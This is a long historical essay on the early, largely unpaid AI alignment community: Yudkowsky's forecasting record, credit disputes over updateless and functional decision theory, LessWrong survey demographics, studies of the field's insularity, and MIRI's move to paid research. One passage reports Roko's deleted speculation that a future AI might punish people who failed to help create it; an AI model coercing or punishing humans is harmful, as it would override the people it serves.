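Readers can check old forecasts against what happened if someone has kept the posts. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, read many early papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the history of the field, and came to think that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. He gave his reasons in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), after Yudkowsky had begun to write that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone.

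His clearest examples are the oldest. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first. In 2001 the Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team working in a basement with little computing power. After a few deep insights, its AI would start to rewrite itself. He thought economic output might then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Garfinkel considers this very likely wrong, since AI has advanced through huge amounts of computing and data. He thinks Hanson's side, which put more weight on both, has held up better.

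Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had important gaps. Many assumed, for example, that AI would improve extremely suddenly, and a number of researchers have since become less sure of that. This criticism is weaker evidence than a prediction that missed its date, because it depends on whether Garfinkel is right about the gaps.

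Critics mostly attacked his choice of examples. One pointed out that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first two forecasts, and that his website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Yudkowsky had also described the 2001 forecast as only a guess. The same critic still expected sudden progress, and was confident they could write a more damaging list about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the charitable movement that many of these people belong to. Another critic argued that anyone who opens up a new subject will get some things badly wrong, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making large claims.

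Garfinkel himself had called the examples "cherry-picked" and written that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He later admitted that he should have explained how he chose them. He had used the first ones that came to mind, and hadn't wanted to spend the time on a thorough count. He also accepted that he had done too little to defend his conclusion that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. But he wouldn't excuse the nanotechnology forecast as a youthful essay, because Yudkowsky had helped found an organisation and worked there for years partly because of that belief.

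A list of bad forecasts can show that someone was badly wrong several times, but not how often. Garfinkel's examples support his more limited claim that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and even the critic who defended pioneers thought there was a good case for that. To go further, somebody would have to collect all of Yudkowsky's forecasts and score them. Scoring would be difficult because many had no probability attached.

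### Was academic review the right standard?

Academic reviewers could be careless or lack the relevant expertise, and the baffling conference review Dai received may have been one example. One professor in the 2016 exercise wrote that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities" after looking "not very carefully" at two or three of their other papers, but advised treating part of this judgment very skeptically.

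Soares gave a better reason for working outside universities. MIRI chose questions that no established field was likely to take up, because it hoped some would be fairly easy once people stopped using the standard methods. His examples included using Löb's theorem to make programs cooperate. Work like this has few natural journals or referees, and the people doing it may not know what neighbouring fields have already done. Reviewers of the paper on late answers complained of this, and Soares agreed that its notation was more unusual than it needed to be.

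Some philosophers liked the forum's decision theory and were sorry that nobody had written it up for them. David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, told LessWrong members that he had tried to interest colleagues in it but they needed a really clear statement of the ideas. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He disagreed with the theory but thought the paper made a significant point. He also thought the paper was unclear and took too little account of earlier work.

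Chalmers and Schwarz were asking for better explanations, which the hobbyists could have supplied without a university post. AlephNeil and McAllister had begun to explain updateless decision theory better, but they wrote for people who already read LessWrong. An academic referee would have made the authors explain their ideas to people who didn't.

### Rules proposed in 2026

Professional alignment research has problems with checking too. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. Navaie scored the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Strangers on a forum went through Slepnev's theorem line by line, which is more outside checking than any of the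 ten papers cited.

Navaie proposes eight principles for the field, among them openness, independent verification and an honest account of uncertainty. How much they demand depends on what people will use a claim for:

| Kind of claim | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Early ideas and hypotheses | Label conjectures, list the main uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| Experimental results that guide research | Publish the plan of analysis in advance, report failures as well as successes, give others what they need to repeat the work |
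| Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe | Get independent replication or a determined attempt to refute the claim |
| Claims used to justify releasing a system or making policy | Meet all eight principles, with exceptions only for dangerous information |

Most of the hobbyists' posts belong in the first row, where the duties are light. Slepnev met one of these duties by warning about his own proof. The duty to disclose conflicts of interest would have applied to Yudkowsky, who was paid by an institute that used his arguments to raise money.

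However, a blog post can move down the table even if its text doesn't change. If a government based policy on an old LessWrong argument, Navaie's full set of duties would apply to it, and an unpaid author could hardly afford to commission a hostile replication. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets to pay people to try to refute important claims. That could help amateurs as much as laboratories, if someone considered the amateurs' claims important enough to test.

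The rules fit experiments best. Publishing an analysis plan in advance doesn't help verify a proof, and nobody can replicate an argument about strategy. The most useful rule for forecasters is to keep a running record of their uncertainties and report how accurate their probabilities turn out to be. If Yudkowsky had kept such a record from 1999, Garfinkel could have scored every forecast in it instead of having to pick examples.

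## Who received credit

Academic journals check work and help settle who did it first. Each article has named authors, a date and a fixed text, and scholars expect anyone who uses the idea to cite it. A forum post also has a date, often to the minute, so it is good evidence of who had an idea first. But many academics don't count a post as a publication, and a referee is unlikely to turn down a paper for overlooking one.

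Names are also harder to follow on a forum. In *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Slepnev appears under his own name in the entries and as cousin_it in a list of things still to add, with no indication that they are the same man. When members delete their accounts, LessWrong keeps their posts but no longer shows who wrote them.

### How papers cite the posts

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a good test of who received credit, because it is so close to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and one of its authors had discussed the subject with Dai on LessWrong for years. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) call the theory "entirely new" in *Functional Decision Theory*, then list six writers who had explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT". These include Dai, Yudkowsky himself and Gary Drescher, who took part in the LessWrong discussions and had published the book *Good and Real* in 2006. Dai's 2009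 post is the only forum post among the paper's 47 references.

The paper mentions Drescher a second time, for inventing the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. It doesn't mention Vladimir Nesov, perhaps simply because it doesn't use his counterfactual mugging. It thanks no individuals.

Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of the transparent boxes shows how much FDT shares with Dai's theory. An agent that sees the million and updates on it takes both boxes, because that yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. An FDT agent still counts the cases in which it would have found the box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent values taking one box at about $990,000 and taking both at about $11,000, so it takes one. Dai's 2009 algorithm also counted outcomes that its observations had ruled out, while Yudkowsky's earlier theory, as people usually model it, did not. Yudkowsky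 and Soares cite nobody for this step. They also say in two footnotes that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, again citing nobody, although Dai had posted the same fix to his own theory in 2010.

Seven months earlier, MIRI had announced a shorter paper that gave Dai much more credit. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) calls FDT a generalization of Dai's "updateless decision theory" and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. It cites neither Drescher nor Nesov. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2017), calls FDT "MIRI's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory".

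Soares later gave one reason why the theory had a new name and why he and his colleagues didn't cite Dai much. Dai disagreed with them about how an agent should imagine making a different choice. In Dai's version, the agent treats "my code outputs *a*" as a piece of information and asks what else is then likely to be true. In the FDT papers, the agent sets the output to *a* on a diagram of what depends on what, and traces the effects. If V is the value of the outcome, Dai's agent maximises

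E(V | output = *a*),

and theirs maximises

E(V | do(output = *a*)).

Soares recalled that this was also a reason Dai had declined to be a co-author. Dai confirmed it, saying that people would have wondered whether he had changed his mind. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added that "UDT" had come to mean several things and that the new version would be easier to explain to professional decision theorists. The change did confuse at least one forum member, who had put off reading the longer paper because it never mentioned UDT.

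So nobody used Dai's theory without his knowledge. But his refusal to be an author didn't justify leaving out citations, and neither did the disagreement, which was about only one part of the theory. A footnote in the longer paper even describes Dai's preferred version, without naming him, as something that "some functional decision theorists" hope to make work. Yudkowsky and Soares were just as brief about Yudkowsky's own earlier theory, which suggests that they were rushed or wanted a fresh start more than that they meant to slight Dai.

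Later papers differ in how they relate updatelessness to FDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality, which makes it easy to recognize what FDT shares with Dai's theory. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains updateless choice and then refers readers to FDT for a useful generalization.

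Nesov gets more credit in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which grew out of Demski and Garrabrant's prize-winning entry. It cites his 2009 post for counterfactual mugging and gives an equivalent card game. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² whatever the card is. If she draws a low card, she wants to show it, because then *p* is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses 1 whenever she draws a high card, or 1/2 on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses only 1/4 each time. By then, Nesov's puzzle had become a standard example that researchers could restate without Omega or the $100.

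### Ideas with no public post

Some ideas circulated only in private, so there was nothing to cite. In April 2010 Drescher proposed a problem called "agent simulates predictor" to a closed mailing list on decision theory. It concerns an agent with enough computing power to work out what its predictor has done. Slepnev made the problem public on LessWrong in May 2011, in a post that credited Drescher. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) cites that post, and *Timeline of decision theory* relies on it for the attribution to Drescher. Without Slepnev's acknowledgment, the public evidence would suggest that he thought of the problem first.

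Dai sent the same list a further version of his theory, UDT2, in 2011. Slepnev described the idea in a 2013 blog post. The timeline's source for the 2011 date is a 2016 comment in which Dai also said that others had made similar proposals.

Joshua Von Korff, who had thought of a case much like Nesov's, may have lost more credit. The long FDT paper's main argument for its theory is that a single rule recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the "smoking lesion" problem, where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. By May 2007, when the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about their conversations, Von Korff had apparently devised a procedure that gave both answers. Easwaran's post doesn't make clear whether Von Korff ever wrote it up, and the FDT paper doesn't mention him. Without a written version, nobody can tell how similar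 the two rules were.

### Was Dai ignored for a decade?

Dai wrote in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* that people had ignored several of his ideas for so long that he gave up hope of getting much feedback until others rediscovered or popularized them. In the discussion, he put the delay at "up to a decade or two" for any given topic. He named some exceptions: Nick Szabo had invented a currency similar to b-money at nearly the same time, members of the Cypherpunks mailing list found b-money promising but did little to develop it, and Hal Finney paid attention to several of Dai's ideas.

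The best independent evidence concerns b-money, which Dai published in 1998. According to *wei dai*, a biographical page about him, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor Satoshi Nakamoto emailed Dai on 22 August 2008 to ask what year to give when citing it. Nakamoto had no known academic post but took more trouble over the citation than many academics would have. The Bitcoin paper came out on 31 October with b-money as its first reference, ten years after b-money was published, as Dai says. Dai also believes that Nakamoto reinvented the idea, but this is less certain because the email described the coming paper as an expansion of b-money.

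The claim is only partly true of updateless decision theory. Dai's messages of 2001 and 2006 had little effect, but he revived the idea himself in a much simpler form, and his 2009 post had drawn 142 comments by 2018. Academic philosophers did ignore it for longer. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves said in a podcast interview that one reason was that nobody had written up such theories with the precision her field expects. Dai accepts that he and others have not found a rigorous version without serious open problems, and says he dislikes writing academic papers.

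Some academics could make the same complaint about LessWrong. When Dai wondered in public why no academic had reinvented his ideas, critics pointed to Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", a 1990 proposal about sticking to the plan you made at the start, and to Christopher Meacham's 2010 theory. Dai agreed that Meacham's theory seemed equivalent to an updateless version of the standard theories, but replied that no academic had combined this with treating the agent as an algorithm whose output might appear in several places, at least before the FDT papers. He also pointed out that he had cited a 1997 paper whose authors described a similar idea but disliked it.

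The evidence for Dai's other examples is thinner. In January 1999 he posted a theory that weights observers by how simply a computer program could pick them out. He says that Paul Christiano later arrived at it independently, and Holden Karnofsky has discussed it at length on a podcast. Dai also describes himself as the first to argue for pausing AI development because safety is technically so difficult. His October 2004 SL4 thread shows that he argued for a pause early, but proving he was first would require searching everything other people wrote.

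These are also the ideas that caught on. Timelines lists many others, including a "human capital market", a market approach to terrorism and a plan for advanced civilisations to dump waste heat into black holes. To know whether Dai's judgement was as unusual as he suspects, one would have to count those too.

### Work that left no name

Soares and Levinstein write that FDT came out of "largely unpublished" dialogue between "a number of collaborators", but don't name them. Whether a paper names its helpers depends on the authors' habits. The 2014 paper on cooperating programs credits Slepnev for his theorem and thanks 15 people for comments, while the long FDT paper, from the same institute, thanks nobody.

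Comments are easy to miss because they appear under someone else's post. Abram Demski's objection to whitelisting changed the direction of Alexander Turner's work, but someone looking for Demski's research would have no reason to open Turner's post. Most of the people who tested Slepnev's first proof are even harder to trace, since they signed with usernames and never wrote about it again.

Wiki editors get even less credit. On 13 August 2009, the day he posted his new decision theory, Dai wrote a LessWrong wiki page explaining Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem. In 2011 he released a browser script that made the forum easier to read. Both contributions are recorded under his name because Timelines has a catalogue of his work, and few other volunteers have one.

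The Singularity Institute's volunteers depended on the institute for credit. Christian Rovner and the others who volunteered in spring 2004 are known because Tyler Emerson thanked them in a bulletin. Volunteers who proofread papers a page at a time in 2013 earned points on Youtopia that would have meant nothing to an employer. Proofreading rarely earns authorship at universities either, but universities at least pay their administrators and copy editors.

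### The archivists

Much of this history can be traced only because individuals collected it. Issa Rice wrote the first version of *Timeline of decision theory*, which follows ideas through emails, blog posts and single comments that an academic bibliography would leave out. One entry records a message Finney sent in July 2002 that, according to Dai, came "pretty close" to some of the ideas behind Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. The message was a reply in one of Dai's threads, and hardly anyone would have found it if Dai hadn't pointed it out.

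The timeline lists subjects that still need more coverage, including academic decision theory, some of Jessica Taylor's work, a discussion between Vanessa Kosoy and Demski, and several of Slepnev's posts, though Rice didn't yet know enough to say which. David Gauthier and Meacham, the philosophers whose proposals most resemble Dai's, appear only in this list. The summary at the top labels everything up to 2006 "the bad old days". Someone who learned the subject from this page would think it began with Drescher, Yudkowsky and Dai.

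It recommends four related timelines, three about organisations or AI safety in general and one about Dai. The Dai timeline mainly includes mailing-list threads that he started, and warns that it probably misses substantial posts in other people's threads. Under this rule, it also omits what happened later in his own threads. For example, it lists his June 2002 message attacking a common assumption about observers, but not the reply in which he withdrew the claim.

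Individuals also host copies of early material. Dai's domain holds the SL4 archive, and the writer Gwern keeps a copy of Dai's home page, *Wei Dai*, with its links to b-money and his early papers. Finney once had a website about Dai's theory of observers, udassa.com, but the domain was already for sale when the Internet Archive first captured it. Another of Finney's pages on the theory survives as a copy on someone else's site, though Rice couldn't tell whether the lost site had different content.

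Uneven preservation can distort the history even if nobody acted unfairly. People save what they admire or have used, and Dai was widely admired and an archivist. A critic who posted for two years and then left probably had neither advantage.

### The case for giving ideas away

Dai argues for open posting in *Forum participation as a research strategy*, writing that his best ideas came from taking part in mailing lists and forums, and that he received some recognition as a result. He was still embarrassed to tell people that, as an "independent researcher", he mostly commented on other people's posts.

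Ideas moved faster in public. Less than five months passed between Nesov's puzzle and Dai's theory, which solved it. Drescher's problem stayed on the private list for 13 months, and Yudkowsky held people up for as long as he kept his timeless theory to himself. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which presented FDT, was ready in March 2017 but didn't appear in *The Journal of Philosophy* until May 2020. Posts may also have found more readers. In a later discussion, one participant suggested writing an academic paper and linking to it from the forum, so that both the public and academics could find it. Another replied that this helps a bit, but that links to long PDFs lose about 80% of their readers there.

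Dai might not have seen Nesov's puzzle in time if Nesov had waited to publish it under proper authorship. But work can be published quickly and still name its authors and cite its sources. A footnote to Dai's 2010 post would have taken a minute to write.

Many contributors probably didn't mind the lack of credit. Dai turned down co-authorship of a paper on a theory close to his own, and said he was "not really complaining" about academia because his ideas were already more popular than he had expected. Someone who posted a careful explanation under the name "AlephNeil" probably wasn't counting on it for a career. But two of the AI Alignment Prize's winners said they valued the recognition more than the money, and people who left because nobody noticed their work had little reason to return and say so. Dai had also made enough money to retire in his twenties, and a missing citation could matter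 much more to a student who hoped to be paid for alignment research one day.

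## The range of people and approaches

A researcher who depends on one laboratory or funder has a reason to accept its view of the problem. Unpaid contributors had no salary to lose, so they were free to explore more widely. But they mostly joined because they came across the same website and liked what they read there, and a forum that grows this way may attract people who already think alike. Such a group can still explore a wide range of approaches, because people with very similar backgrounds can hold very different ideas.

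### Four approaches

Wei Dai, who was living on the money from his software, came to think that philosophy was the main obstacle to AI alignment. An AI that acts for people will have to deal with questions such as what is worth wanting, which philosophers have argued about for centuries. Nobody can say exactly what makes a person good at answering these questions, so programmers can't give a machine that ability or check that it has it. Few employers would have paid someone to reach this conclusion, because it gives a research team nothing to build.

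Vanessa Kosoy wanted more mathematics, and her prize-winning agenda drew on learning theory, the branch of computer science in which researchers prove how quickly a learner can improve. A typical theorem limits the learner's "regret", the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it would have got if it had understood its surroundings from the start. Such a guarantee fails if a single mistake can be permanent, because a learner that has to try everything will eventually make that mistake. Kosoy therefore studied agents that can hand a decision to an adviser who knows which actions to avoid. Mowshowitz and Slepnev particularly liked that she explained her choice of problems concretely enough for people to disagree with her.

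Paul Christiano set out his early proposals on a blog while he was a student. In one of them, the AI takes whichever action its human overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it for a long time, rather than maximising a goal of its own. Nobody has to write down human values in advance. But the overseer may not understand what a very capable machine is proposing, so Christiano also looked for ways AI systems could help the overseer judge. The idea suited machine learning better than most of the forum's work, because a program can learn to predict people's ratings.

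Gordon Worley, whose memories are one of the main sources on the SL4 list, started from phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience. Alignment theorists usually described people and machines as maximising a utility function. Worley thought this assumed too much, and he tried to state the problem so that it also covered minds with confused or conflicting preferences.

These four people disagreed about what was missing, and a single employer in 2014 would probably not have paid for all of them. That is some evidence that unpaid work widened the field, but Christiano had a university place and MIRI later supported Kosoy, so some of this variety came from people with institutional support. The four may also be unrepresentative, since they are easy to remember because they differ so much. Nobody seems to have sorted the forum's posts by approach, and a count might well find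 that most of the technical ones were about decision theory and logic.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) made such a count for the professional field, using 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Three subjects accounted for 72% of the papers: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (35%); red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its faults (19%); and alignment training (18%). About 94% of the papers relied on automated measurements. Christiano's proposal would fit under alignment training, but Dai's and Worley's questions would be hard to place.

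The comparison isn't quite fair to the professionals, because 97% of these papers appeared at conferences and in journals on machine learning or language processing, where an essay on phenomenology would be out of place. People who work on the same few subjects can also disagree about nearly everything else. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts how they expected advanced AI to turn out and what mistakes the field had made. The interviewer told them to give their own views rather than defer to others, and found them more divided than outsiders might suppose.

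### Who used LessWrong

LessWrong surveyed its readers in 2009, when fewer than 200 people replied, and again on a larger scale in 2011 and 2012.

| | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,090 | 1,195 |
| Men | 89% | 89% |
| Women | 8% | 10% |
| Average age | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| White | 86% | 85% |
| Students | 43% | 41% |
| Working for a business | 38% | 31% |
| Teaching at a university | 4% | 5% |
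| Field is AI | 4% | 3% |
| Field is philosophy | 4% | 3% |

In 2012, 55% of the respondents lived in the United States and another 20% in Britain, Canada or Australia. Computing was by far the most common occupation, and 29% did practical computing work. Law, psychology and the other social sciences, excluding economics, together made up about 6%. Bill Hibbard had complained in 2003 that the Singularity Institute ignored politics, and a forum with so few lawyers and social scientists was unlikely to make up for that.

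The surveys covered the site's readers, most of whom did no alignment research. Nearly half of those who replied in 2012 had never posted or commented, and only 102 had written for the main section of the site. The people who worked on alignment may have been more or less varied than the readers surveyed. Participation was also voluntary, and the organiser of the 2012 survey found that many people close to the community hadn't heard of it.

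Even so, men were such a large majority, and their share changed so little in a year, that better sampling would probably not have changed the results much. The share of women had tripled since 2009, but only to 8%.

Free time probably explains part of the pattern. Someone with a demanding job and small children can't easily spend a month as an unpaid visiting fellow or work through a long proof in the evenings. In 2012, 88% of respondents had no children, which is less surprising given that their average age was 28. Only 12 people, or 1%, described themselves as independently wealthy, so very few readers were in Dai's position. The median income was $35,000 among the 644 who reported one.

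One former research associate of the Singularity Institute, who worked at Google at the time, recalled joining to do the mathematics of decision theory. He found less mathematics than he had hoped for and a great many emails about saving the world. He felt overwhelmed trying to keep up with the emails on top of his job, and left the programme later that year.

### Did similar people think alike?

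The same surveys also covered opinions, and LessWrong respondents largely agreed on some questions. Philosophers have been divided over Newcomb's problem since 1969, but among those who chose an answer in the 2012 survey, 726 said they would take one box and 78 said they would take both.

They were much less united on the prisoner's dilemma, which is just as central to the forum's decision theory. About 29% would defect, 27% would cooperate and 25% weren't sure. They also didn't all share Eliezer Yudkowsky's main worry. When asked in the survey which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, 13.5% chose unfriendly AI, while 23% chose an engineered pandemic and 14.5% chose environmental collapse.

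Women on the forum were more sceptical than men of at least some futurist claims, which suggests that a different mix of people would have brought different opinions. In the 2011 survey, men on average gave a 24.7% chance that someone now living would reach the age of 1,000, while women gave 9.2%. The gap was almost the same the next year, although men and women gave nearly identical probabilities for the existence of God. The published results don't include the same comparison for AI risk, which would have been more useful here. Only 92 women answered the first survey and 120 the second, and women who found LessWrong's ideas absurd had presumably gone elsewhere.

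### Leaving it to Yudkowsky

Many members had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing. In 2012, 22% of respondents had followed LessWrong since its days as part of Overcoming Bias, and another 22% had found it through his popular fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. More than half had read roughly half or more of his essays on rationality. Shared reading like this makes discussion quicker, because nobody has to explain the basic terms, but it also means that a mistake in the essays could mislead many people at once.

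Some of those closest to the Singularity Institute seem to have left the hardest part of the work to Yudkowsky. In a 2010 forum discussion, a former visiting fellow said he had tried to get the others to work out what problems a theory of Friendly AI would have to solve. He recalled that they usually said they should leave all thinking about Friendliness to Yudkowsky, but added that he might not have pressed the point as clearly as he thought. Another forum member called their reaction disturbing but unsurprising, and asked why the programme wasn't encouraging such work.

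The complaint came up because a current fellow had just announced that things were changing. He and others had lists of hundreds of problems and were trying to combine them into a plan. But they preferred to work quietly, partly because outsiders might mistake a fellow's rough ideas for the institute's views. Vladimir Slepnev was furious that anyone would hide such lists from the forum. The fellow replied that the group wasn't hiding anything important and just didn't want to publicise half-finished brainstorming. He put some of his own ideas on a new blog that day.

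Yudkowsky could also decide what people discussed. In 2010 he deleted a post by a member called Roko, who had speculated that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but hadn't helped create it. Members were still arguing about the deletion many years later. Some thought Yudkowsky had overreacted and made a minor post famous, while others thought Roko shouldn't have published an idea he himself considered dangerous to read.

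The forum's best technical work suggests that deference didn't stop people from working independently. Dai posted his decision theory without waiting for Yudkowsky's, and had already argued on SL4 against the institute's whole plan. But people like him and Slepnev, who were confident enough to go ahead without permission, probably weren't typical. If deference did harm, it was by discouraging people who never posted anything, and they can't be counted.

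The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, they can do this by, for instance, posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, but doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. This keeps out people who have impressive jobs but nothing to contribute. It also means that people with unfamiliar approaches have to persuade those most used to the familiar ones.

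### The 2024 study

Outside researchers have studied how this community works. Shazeda Ahmed noticed its members at events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley, and saw them as tightly clustered but outside the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving large sums to AI safety through his Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see what such a close-knit group would do with the money, and how outsiders came to join the group.

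Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began with the people the fund supported, then examined web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize contests. Ahmed also interviewed community members. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they conclude that several overlapping movements have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruiting people and producing research support each other. A student who joins a reading group finds the forums, reads the research there, chooses a career in the field and may then write research that later students read.

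In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed said that people in the community built quickly on each other's forum posts, which were not peer reviewed, and that much of the labour was voluntary. Most members came from computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and they tended to read the same few books. She found the community less interdisciplinary than its reputation suggested. She also described most of her interviewees as very earnest and said that not all considered themselves effective altruists.

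Her list of disciplines is close to the one in LessWrong's surveys a decade earlier, which makes both more believable. The AI Alignment Prize may also have narrowed the field. The same people judged every round, and Slepnev's advice to start from mathematics and computer science was reasonable, but newcomers could also infer from it what kind of idea was likely to win. Still, the judges rewarded some work in other styles, such as Dai's essay on the corruption of values.

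The study has limits as evidence about the unpaid years. Ahmed's group began after large donors had arrived, so some of what they saw may be the effect of money. They also chose not to examine neighbouring communities, such as AI ethics researchers, in depth, and without a comparison it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually close-knit or typical of a small field. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's papers, which is a fairly friendly kind of check, similar to comments on a forum.

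*What holds AI safety together?* mapped who had written with whom in 200 safety papers and found that academics and company researchers formed separate clusters. Chains of co-authors linked more than 95% of the authors, but one joint paper is enough to connect two large groups that otherwise don't work together. The network depended heavily on people with more than one affiliation, who made up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of those who did most to connect the rest.

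### What defenders answer

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, argues that the community is too varied to dismiss as insular. Its supporters come from many countries and include computer scientists, law professors and people who would lose money if governments restricted AI. He quotes Ahmed's group on the community's influence but doesn't respond directly to their study.

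Frazier's argument depends on whom he counts as part of the community. He includes people who share its concerns even if they have never called themselves members, and mentions the philosopher Luciano Floridi's project on AI ethics at Yale. A group defined by shared concerns will look varied if enough people have them. Ahmed and her colleagues were describing a smaller group, people who read the same forums and apply to the same funders, which could be quite uniform even if Frazier is right about the larger one.

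A better defence is that closeness is useful. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in any other field. Transformer's reporter, though critical of the field, praised LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for quick, detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in academic venues.

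The years of unpaid work partly support this defence. Hobbyists could hardly have made progress on cooperation by proof if they had waited three months for each comment. But speed helps people develop an idea they already like, and does little to bring in someone who thinks the idea is mistaken. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger reported that one reason researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at ordinary machine learning conferences was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

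### Did the focus on idealised agents delay other work?

Early alignment theorists mostly studied perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power, but companies eventually built neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. In a recent LessWrong debate about the movement's mistakes, members disagreed about whether the theorists' focus had been a poor choice.

One critic thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory as tidy as those in physics, and that work such as the proofs about cooperating programs therefore had to rest on absurd simplifications. The original poster replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, since a subject nobody understands yet looks just as messy as one that really is messy. Another member added that very few people had ever tried to find such a theory, whereas enormous effort had gone into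 improving deep learning.

The reply about Newton shows that a simple theory could exist, but not that anyone was close to finding one. Slepnev, whose own theorem was under discussion, didn't claim that anyone was. He said he saw little connection between agent foundations and the alignment of AI systems now under development. He called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige.

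His comment also bears on whether the theory delayed research on machine learning, which it could only have done if the people working on the theory would otherwise have worked on machine learning. Slepnev does mathematics because he loves it, and if LessWrong had discussed only neural networks in 2010, he might have found another hobby. Christiano worked on both kinds of problem, so the theory didn't prevent him from changing direction. There was also little reason in 2009 to expect neural networks to become the leading approach to AI. The charge of delay is more persuasive for the years after about 2014, when deep learning was advancing quickly and MIRI was using donors' money to hire people for the older style of research.

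Some participants thought that the theorists had at least done no harm, but that safety-minded people who joined or funded AI companies had helped speed up the race. Others doubted that anyone could have done much better. They argued that making weak AI systems more capable was easier than aligning them, and that any warning about powerful AI would make some people want to build it.

Dai criticised MIRI on different grounds. He said that for years it had planned to have a small team, with perhaps a single philosopher, build a Friendly AI that would improve itself. He thought this strategy so poor that he was surprised the original post hadn't mentioned it, and said a larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have paid for the attempt. When the post's author asked how he knew MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai cited its stated plans from around 2013, which he couldn't remember it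 retracting until much later. He also cited a former employee, who had told him MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards general AI. He acknowledged that by 2016 it was moving towards a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task.

This is partly second-hand, and other readers doubted that Dai had described the plan fairly. The post's author also argued that the plan would have failed safely, because its first step was to understand how agents work, and a team stuck there would never have reached the dangerous part. That is a fair defence of the order of the steps, but it doesn't explain why a small team should have expected to finish them. Unpaid contributors such as Dai and Hibbard had been challenging the institute's strategy since the days of SL4, but a small paid staff decided what the institute would do.

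## From unpaid work to paid posts

At the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute decided to spend a much larger share of its money on research. It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and planned to put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. Luke Muehlhauser told supporters that, after twelve years of building a movement, there were enough qualified researchers to recruit, "if we can afford to hire them". Several of the people it hired over the next few years had started as unpaid contributors.

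### A week of mathematics as a job interview

From 11 to 17 November 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz worked on a single problem at the Singularity Institute's office in Berkeley. The institute mainly wanted to test its ideas about the best team size and find out whether the problem was tractable, though one week with one team couldn't show whether three people or six would have done better. It saw only a small chance of success in that time, but the four thought they had got a significant result, worth one to three papers if published. The institute went on to hold a series of workshops, including the one in April 2013 that led to the paper on cooperating programs.

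The workshops soon became the main way to get a research job at the institute. In December 2012 it made Herreshoff and Barasz research associates, along with Bill Hibbard and Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student at the University of Vienna who had written about logical uncertainty on LessWrong. Fallenstein attended four workshops and contributed to several new results. In March 2014 the institute, by then called MIRI, hired her.

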